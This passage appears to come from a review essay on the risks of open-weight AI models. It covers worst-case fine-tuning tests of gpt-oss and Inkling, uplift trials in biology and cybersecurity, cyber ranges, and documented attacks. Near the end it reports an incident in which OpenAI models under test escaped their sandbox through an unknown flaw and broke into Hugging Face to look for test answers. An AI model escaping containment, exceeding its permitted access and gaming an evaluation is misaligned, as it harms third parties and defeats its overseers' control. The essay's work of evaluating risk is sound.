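An agent can also improve a lot without completing any challenge. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used ten challenges in which the agent has to take full control of another machine. No agent succeeded in their preliminary tests. They then divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from public write-ups, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. The best of the ten models they benchmarked completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. If fine-tuning had raised a model from 15% to 30% of the checkpoints, its count of captured flags might have been zero both before and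 after.

A finding of no gain is therefore only as good as the effort behind it. A reviewer should ask for evidence on these points:

- **Does the method work anywhere?** The team should apply it to a model that is known to improve, such as one of the Qwen3 models, and reproduce a gain of about the published size.
- **Did the model learn from the data?** It should predict trajectories that the team held back from training better than it did before, and make fewer formatting errors in the scaffold.
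- **Had the gains levelled off?** Scores for several amounts and sources of training data show whether more or better data might still help.
- **Why did the remaining attempts fail?** If the logs show broken tools or attempts that ran out of time, the score says little about the model's limit.
- **How hard did the team try?** It should state its expertise, working time and computing budget, and how many versions it trained, so that the reviewer can compare them with the assumed adversary's.
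- **What gain could the test have missed?** The team should fix the smallest gain that would matter before testing, then show that the confidence interval excludes it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method by Kaplan that closely parallels the first and last points. Kaplan measured how technical changes affect a model's output. The method compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference, and includes changes with a known effect, which the test should detect. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

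A team that trains many versions of a model can mistake the luckiest for the best. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 5% on 40 challenges. On average each will solve two, but the best of the ten will solve about four, and reporting only that one would make the success rate look like about 10%. Wei and colleagues avoided this by keeping separate challenges for the final test. If a developer picks the best version on one set of challenges and measures its gain on another, it can train as many versions as it likes without inflating the result.

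## Worst-case fine-tuning by developers before release

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible before releasing the weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which was released in August 2025, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how capable the model could become compared with other models, and how easily someone with the released weights could repeat the fine-tuning.

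OpenAI made three variants of a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. It used reinforcement learning on the first only to remove refusals. It trained the second to do as well as possible in biology, and the third to do as well as possible in cybersecurity. The first variant is a control, so comparing the other two with it helps show what the capability training added.

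### Training for biology

The biology data included public and internal question sets, material for practising research with a web browser, examples that reward compliance, and synthetic tasks on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues added the synthetic tasks because the model had trailed experts most on this skill in early experiments.

For example, one model changes "lukewarm water" to "boiling water" in a bread recipe, and the model in training has to work out why the dough won't rise. The grader already has the correct answer, so no expert needs to check each response. That makes such tasks easy to produce in bulk, but errors invented by a model may be easier to spot than the mistakes people make in a laboratory.

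The table shows the trained model's scores on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores come from OpenAI's model card, except the one for the long-form questions, which comes from Wallace and colleagues' paper.

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
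| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things practitioners know but seldom write down | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in an altered version of a published protocol | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the experts' consensus | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

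Scores rose substantially on many of these tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser. On the two protocol tests, which the synthetic tasks most resemble, the model still scored below the experts. Wallace and colleagues don't describe a version trained without the synthetic tasks, so it is unknown how much those tasks contributed.

OpenAI also compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three tests.

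SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped OpenAI run four more tests, covering dangerous pathogens, laboratory methods, virology problems and rare specialist expertise. On average, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing. Nobody had fine-tuned the DeepSeek model for the comparison, which may explain part of the gap.

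Wallace and colleagues tried to raise the scores further by having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help on the only test for which they report it, the multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss could learn about biology in its original training by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. After they removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models had similar biology scores.

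Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary may therefore gain little, at least in the short term, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because many facts in the discarded half probably also appear in the half that OpenAI kept. The result is therefore little guide to the effect of training on documents that the filter removed completely. Wallace and colleagues themselves list restoring the filtered documents as a possible way to raise the scores.

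### Training for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. They used a separate public collection to decide when to stop training, and kept professional challenges for the final test. The model worked in an isolated Linux system with common security tools.

The trained model also had a web browser. To keep it from looking up solutions, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search repeatedly for sites with solutions and blocked every site it found. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating afterwards. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Blocking whole websites may also have removed some general teaching material, so a real attacker might get slightly more from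 a browser.

The trained model's pass@12 score on the professional challenges was slightly higher than the original model's, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained model's score was three percentage points below o3's.

The error margins are probably too narrow. Wallace and colleagues describe them as 95% intervals but use the 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits, which gives 90% intervals. They also calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts at each challenge, which accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for chance in which challenges were included. The result is therefore compatible with either no gain or a moderate one.

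Wallace and colleagues tried other methods in case reinforcement learning was the wrong choice:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful trajectories from an unreleased predecessor of o3.
- They had gpt-oss reword those trajectories before training on them, because a model may learn poorly from text it would never have written itself.
- They had the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best.

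None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

More attempts would raise the score, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to the curve

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. Their estimate of 367 attempts per challenge, to solve 75% of the professional set, comes from this curve. The model card mentions 16 attempts per challenge. If the curve rests on those, it extends more than twenty times beyond the data, so 367 is better read as "hundreds" than as a precise number.

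The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to plan an attack and link several steps together. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The two OpenAI documents give different accounts of the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, no model solved a range even then. When every model scores zero, the test can't show whether training helped, because a model that gets most of the way through an attack scores the same as one that fails at the start.

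### Why cyber training helped Qwen3 more than gpt-oss

Training on Cyber-Zero's simulated trajectories raised the largest Qwen3 model's score by about half. OpenAI had more money, a stronger teacher model and its own best training methods, but its fine-tuning produced almost no measurable gain.

Wallace and colleagues attribute this mainly to gpt-oss's earlier training, which already included a lot of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Most of the model's remaining failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misjudged how long commands would run, had trouble with its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. They argue that if extensive training hadn't fixed these problems, a little more training on security was unlikely to. Removing refusals and adding a browser, the two changes that had helped most in biology, made no real difference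 in security.

The Qwen3 results fit this explanation. After training, Qwen3 got stuck repeating a command less than half as often as before, so some of its improvement came from basic agent skills that gpt-oss probably already had.

The small size of OpenAI's dataset is a less convincing explanation by itself. CTF-Dojo's trajectories came from at most 274 challenges, close to OpenAI's 264, and still helped the same Qwen3 model almost as much as Cyber-Zero's did. The content of the challenges may matter more than their number. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures, and OpenAI no longer reports scores on high-school challenges because they are too easy to be informative, so some of the 264 probably taught gpt-oss very little. The set also covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

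The teacher may also not have been far enough ahead of gpt-oss. The training trajectories came from a predecessor of o3, and the trained gpt-oss scored only three points below o3 on professional challenges. In CyberForge, by contrast, the teacher that helped Gemma 4 31B most scored 16 points higher than Gemma did before training.

Some of the contrast comes from how the two groups measured success. Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3 one attempt per challenge, while OpenAI gave gpt-oss twelve. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt. With one attempt, its expected score on that challenge rises by 20 points. With twelve, it rises by about 7 points, from 93% to 99.8%. OpenAI's measure is good for finding new abilities, but it can understate a large improvement in reliability, which matters to anyone attacking a live system that allows only one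 try.

Qwen3 gained most of its extra flags on high-school and university challenges, which OpenAI couldn't use for testing because it had trained its model on them. On professional challenges, chance could explain Qwen3's improvement too, so neither experiment gives firm evidence of a gain at that level.

The strongest evidence that well-trained agents may still have much to gain comes from 2026, when Yang and colleagues' training nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws in real programs. Qwen 3.5 was already a capable agent. It solves 76.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), compared with 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's model card. The scores come from different set-ups, but the gap makes it hard to argue that Qwen 3.5 gained so much because it started as a weak agent.

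However, Yang and colleagues used training examples that closely resembled the test, and they gave the model one attempt per task. Better instructions might have produced part of the gain without training. Their result therefore doesn't prove that gpt-oss could have improved as much, but it does show that a model with general skill as an agent can still improve a lot at a particular kind of attack, especially when trained on it.

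OpenAI's explanation is probably right about the failures it saw on capture-the-flag challenges, but too narrow to cover everything an adversary might train for. Wallace and colleagues admit that their data was limited and that they used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. A direct test would be to train gpt-oss on CTF-Dojo's trajectories and on examples like those of Yang and colleagues, then score it with one attempt as well as with twelve. Until someone runs that test, reviewers shouldn't treat the small gain as the limit for gpt-oss, and especially not for a newer model.

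### What the outside reviewers found

Before release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, METR (which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities), and Daniel Kang (who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws). The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

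METR (2025) published its own account that October. The draft it received contained preliminary results for o4-mini, so METR made its recommendations without seeing how gpt-oss had responded to the training. OpenAI also limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. A model that beat them there too might have crossed OpenAI's threshold for high risk, so METR wanted training data closer to that test, and OpenAI added the synthetic protocol errors. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and retested every model.

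According to METR, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, possible threats and safeguards together. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them.

The published evidence shows that the trained model stayed below experts on two tests, but it has a serious gap. Readers can't tell how much higher the model's scores would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold the weights, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if the results had been worse.

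One reviewer recommended using a stronger scaffold in all of the tests. OpenAI declined because it had partly tried something similar and expected little further improvement, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the scaffold as a weakness. Another reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it had no other test that measured the same thing.

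OpenAI reports SecureBio's findings in its own words in the model card. Besides the question-based tests, SecureBio gave the models longer design problems and agent tasks, and had people probe them by hand. It found the biology-trained gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which had no such training, but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Gpt-oss had roughly equalled o3 on the average of the four question tests, so a model can evidently match another on short questions and still be less dependable in long work. OpenAI adds that the comparison with DeepSeek is less certain because of how SecureBio connected DeepSeek to a browser.

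METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked it to delete a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change. Because of these constraints, METR's review was not an independent audit of the release, though it was useful for improving the test.

METR also points out that OpenAI's description of the adversary doesn't cover malicious users who build on other developers' work. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publish the weights.

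### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, two weeks later. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), and Inkling-Small has 276 billion.

Before release, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these variants provided no new "uplift" on weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

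"Uplift" usually means how much a model helps people, but here it refers to the variants' scores on the company's tests of dangerous capability, since the company describes no trial with human participants. The company also doesn't report those scores, so outsiders can't check how close the variants came to other models or how precise the tests were.

A more important limitation is that the fine-tuning, as the company describes it, trained the models to comply, not to get better at biology or hacking. A reviewer can learn from the result what Inkling could do for someone who removes its refusals, but not what it could do for someone who then trains it on thousands of successful attacks. Thinking Machines introduces the work as a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but a test of refusal removal can't establish the worst case.

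Thinking Machines calls its test adversarial fine-tuning, but OpenAI uses the same term for tests that also trained the model on biology or hacking tasks and in the use of tools. Readers who see the term in a safety report therefore have to check whether the developer trained the model for dangerous skills or only to comply with harmful requests.

Capability training could plausibly have changed the result. Qwen 3.5, which gained so much from Yang and colleagues' training, repairs software about as well as both Inkling models. Thinking Machines lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 76.4% for Qwen 3.5, 77.6% for Inkling and 80.2% for Inkling-Small. Similar repair scores don't guarantee similar gains from security training, but they make it unsafe to assume that Inkling would gain nothing. The company could readily have tested this, since it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, that offers both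 Inkling models.

Testing both sizes was sensible. Inkling-Small does as well as Inkling on several coding tests, and its compressed version needs about 180 GB of graphics memory instead of 600 GB, so more people could run and modify it. OpenAI concentrated on the larger gpt-oss model.

### Which developers test their models this way

In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one worst-case fine-tuning test of a frontier open-weight model by its developer, which was OpenAI's. Thinking Machines has since run a partial one. It is unclear whether the developers of the other leading open-weight models of 2026 have run comparable tests.

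| Model and developer | Developer's own fine-tuning test | Other known testing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Removed refusals, then trained for biology and cybersecurity; published results | SecureBio ran biology tests; three outside parties reviewed the method |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Removed refusals; published a conclusion without scores | Four outside organisations tested for misuse and other risks |
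| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Unclear | Meta lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among the areas it considers |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Unclear | British and American government bodies tested cyber capabilities |
| GLM (Z.ai) and DeepSeek | Unclear | A British government body tested the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| MiMo (Xiaomi), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) and Nemotron (Nvidia) | Unclear | Unclear |

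"Unclear" includes cases where a developer may have run a test without publishing it, or may have described one too vaguely to identify. For example, a reviewer can't tell from the risk areas in *Muse Glimmer 30B* whether Meta fine-tuned the model before assessing it. This matters for a model of that size because people can fine-tune it far more cheaply than one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

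Government testing fills part of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together while Moonshot AI was preparing to release the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on cybersecurity, so it can't settle questions about biology.

TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Removing its refusals would therefore probably reveal little more about its cyber skill, as with gpt-oss, but training it to carry out attacks might reveal much more. Kimi K3 also starts from a stronger position than gpt-oss, which completed none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, although the two models were tested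 on different networks.

UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. Their developers have since released GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the earlier results don't automatically apply to those. An outside body that tests only a few leading models will often be a version behind. The developer is the only party certain to have the weights, the training tools and enough time before every release.

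## From test scores to harm in the world

A fine-tuned model that solves more test challenges causes harm only when someone successfully uses it against a real target. That person must be able to run the model and act on its output, and the real task must resemble the tasks it was trained on. The attacker must also have working tools or materials and enough time, avoid detection, and find a victim who hasn't fixed the weakness and can't recover quickly.

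If these conditions were independent, the chance of harm would be the product of their probabilities. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting an agent to run properly, the agent has a 20% chance of breaking in, and the attacker has a 30% chance of finishing before anyone reacts. The chance of harm is then 3%, and fine-tuning that doubles the agent's chance of breaking in raises it to 6%. In practice, the conditions affect one another. A faster agent leaves defenders less time, and an agent that needs little guidance makes the user's skill less important.

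### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether people can use a model's biological knowledge comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no lab experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

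The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, that difference is not evidence of an effect by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with a model, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%.

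The participants with models did get further. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. They had more trouble assembling DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

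These results surprised many experts and are a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on written tests, but they don't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models have also improved since, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

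The trial didn't test fine-tuned models either. Its participants used the companies' own models with the safety filters switched off. Those models included o3, and OpenAI's biology-trained version of gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on short question tests. Judging by this indirect comparison, that version of gpt-oss would probably have helped the novices no more than the models they had, but a stronger open-weight model might have helped more.

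Fine-tuning might help most where the model's mistakes held people back, and less where people couldn't judge an answer or lacked practical skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better interfaces or automated laboratory equipment could change how useful a model is.

People gain much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full capability. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that removing refusals would have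 helped them little.

The two trials used different tasks and measures, so the ratio between 4.16 and 1.42 can't be used to convert gains on computer-based tasks into gains in the laboratory. The difference does show why a reviewer can't assume that a gain on written biology tests means an equal gain in practical work.

One of the laboratory trial's authors describes running it in an account published by METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, but he says this plan doesn't suit releases that can't be rolled back, which include open weights.

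But trials can be run before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared access to a pre-release model with ordinary internet access, using 527 usable teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried to balance participants' experience with language models across the groups, which matters because inexperienced users may miss much of what a model can do.

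### People and agents on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial in cybersecurity from RAND, a research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three chains of attacks. Access to AI raised completion of the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone in either group finished the two harder chains. Most of the estimated gains were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

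AI access helped novices most at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them basic skills and enough motivation to continue. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up requests. An open-weight model altered to remove refusals would have spared them that delay, so in this respect the trial may understate what novices could do with one.

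A few months later RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents, without the novices. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agents simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

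The models were newer and could now run commands themselves, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so not every solution was a fresh attack. Even so, the contrast with biology is large, since an agent that can run commands for a novice still can't do the novice's physical lab work.

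Other evidence suggests that AI agents can hinder novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The teams were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the company sells security training. RAND's randomised trial provides better evidence about people using chatbots, but little about novices supervising agents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) uses a more suitable design, in which people work with an AI assistant during a live contest while autonomous agents attempt the same new challenges.

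These results mean that a reviewer deciding whether to release weights can't count on users' lack of skill to limit harm for long. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on separate cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 could probably solve many of RAND's challenges too, although RAND didn't test it.

### What cyber ranges add

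A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one weakness, whereas a cyber range tests whether an agent can sustain a long attack. "The Last Ones", one of UK AISI's ranges, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Over so many steps, small differences in reliability per step become large differences in how often an agent finishes. If an agent gets each step right 93% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it finishes all 32 in about one run in ten. At 98.5%, it finishes about six runs in ten. Real steps aren't equally hard, and an agent can retry some of them. But the calculation shows why a modest improvement on single challenges might matter a great deal in a long attack, and why a model can do well on them and still fail the range.

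UK AISI found some sign of that difference in GLM-5.2. On separate tasks the model performed like the best closed models released four months earlier, but on the range it performed like Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute can't tell from such a result whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Fine-tuning on security trajectories might fix either problem, but each would need different training data.

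Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, got further. UK AISI and CAISI report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. From that one success, the two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. On a harder test of writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Whether a real target is at risk therefore depends on how well it is defended.

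Both institutes note that the range has no one defending the network, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that is known to exist because the designers made sure of it. By May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, had completed both of UK AISI's ranges in the institute's tests. Sperisen and colleagues now want evaluators to add defenders who can spot and stop an attack.

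Models were also tested on these ranges roughly as their developers released them. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and says its figures are probably slightly too low. The large gains from synthetic trajectories were measured on separate challenges, and the gpt-oss model that OpenAI trained for cyber tasks completed none of OpenAI's ranges unaided. It is unknown how far through a range such training would get a model like Kimi K3.

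The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how models perform against real defenders. OpenAI was testing two of its closed models with their safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The intrusion lasted about four days. Hugging Face detected and contained it without OpenAI's help, but only after the models had copied parts of three datasets. Skills measured in tests therefore carried over to an attack on a real company, and detection limited the damage but did not prevent it.

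### Altered models in circulation

Models with their refusals removed are easy to find. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counts more than 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the usual search term. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, in an investigation that appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of the software it used says that people have made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times.

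Those figures show how little effort it now takes to remove refusals, but they are poor measures of danger. The download count comes from the software's author, and one person or an automated system can download the same model many times. The search total counts versions of the same model separately and includes small, weak models as well as strong ones.

The counts also don't measure what people do with the models. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum advised someone planning scam calls to remove a model's refusals. Neither account is evidence that an attack followed. Some people have lawful reasons to use such models, including security research and simulations by law enforcement.

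No comparable count seems to exist for models trained to be better at cyberattacks. Searching for models without refusals would miss many of them, because a publisher may describe the model as a tool for security testing. It would also miss any model a criminal group keeps private. In *LLMs & Ransomware*, SentinelOne predicts that as people fine-tune open models for attack, defenders will find the misuse harder to identify and disrupt.

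### Documented attacks

One criminal campaign clearly involved an open-weight developer's model. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks watched an attacker use DeepSeek to drive an autonomous agent, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*. The agent found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, downloaded an existing exploit and tried it. When that failed, it chose another program and failed again. It did in minutes what would normally take a person many hours. There is no sign that the attacker had altered the model, and the campaign didn't require it, since the exploits were already public.

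In other cases, investigators often can't identify the model. IBM examined a malicious script that a ransomware group had used to keep access to a server for more than a week. The names in the code indicated that a language model had written it as malicious code. IBM couldn't determine which model, though the script's quality suggested a less advanced one. It could have been an open-weight model without refusals or a closed model whose refusals someone had bypassed.

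In July 2026, Sysdig documented an agent-run ransomware operation. Its operator later began destroying victims' trained AI models. Such an attack shows that criminals can use agents, but an agent can run on a closed model as well as an open one.

Documented cases also overrepresent closed models, because developers can monitor those but not open models running on an attacker's own computer. Anthropic, for example, was able to analyse 13,873 observations of malicious activity. No public case appears to tie damage to an open-weight model that someone fine-tuned for attack, but such a case would be hard to recognise.

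### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He considered the open-weight GLM-5.3 about as capable, and he saw little evidence of new harm even though its weights had been public for over a month. Z.ai had held those weights back for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

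Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He largely stands by it but is nervous, and says he should have defined "fine". He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He still thinks humans are good at muddling through such problems, and he gives more credit to people who warned of instability without predicting catastrophe.

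The disclosures are weak evidence against his original claim. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, often so that others can fix it, and defenders using closed models could produce the same surge. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but that industry has a long history of break-ins, and he doesn't treat the theft as a good indicator.

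His original evidence was weak too. A month without visible harm after a release mostly reflects what people can do with the model as published. Collecting training data, fine-tuning a large model and preparing an attack all take longer, and victims may not discover the attack for months. A forecast that "substantial" harm will follow can't be tested unless people agree on how much harm counts as substantial and when it should have occurred.

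An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives firmer evidence about capability. According to Lambert, the group used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to help build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site before they installed a fix, without getting caught.

To show that open-weight models contributed to October's attacks, investigators would need evidence such as a seized computer with the model on it, an agent's records, or a confession. They would also have to ask whether the attacker could have managed with a closed model or ordinary tools. Without such evidence, the month's events can't settle the argument either way. Lambert does cite reports that incident responders were under strain, so defenders had less spare capacity and any additional attack would be harder to contain.

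### Open-weight models in defence

Hugging Face's investigation is the best-documented defensive use. After closed models blocked the work, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Help Net Security reports that this let the team reconstruct the timeline, find which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and judge the damage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company* adds that this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

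Models can also help defenders before an attack. UK AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems that had the same detection tools. Every model found something worth fixing. An organisation with sensitive systems may prefer to do such work with a model it can run privately, although the strongest closed models are still better at finding flaws. Security researchers told NPR that this advantage may keep companies using closed models ahead of attackers who rely on open ones.

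The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they control, but weaker evidence for publishing any particular new model. GLM-5.2 was already public, and withholding a stronger model's weights wouldn't have made it unavailable.

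## Comparing a model with those already available

Attackers can keep using GLM-5.2 too, whatever the next developer decides. Many reviewers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and expert help. Absolute risk is the total risk once the model is public, including the risk that already existed. If people can already download a model that guides a novice through an attack, a second model that does it equally well has little marginal risk, even though the absolute risk is high.

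### Where the argument comes from

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the argument in a form that developers still use. They give the example of an open model that supplies accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Researchers can disagree completely about how much that matters, because the same information is on the public internet. The 25 authors propose six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

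1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
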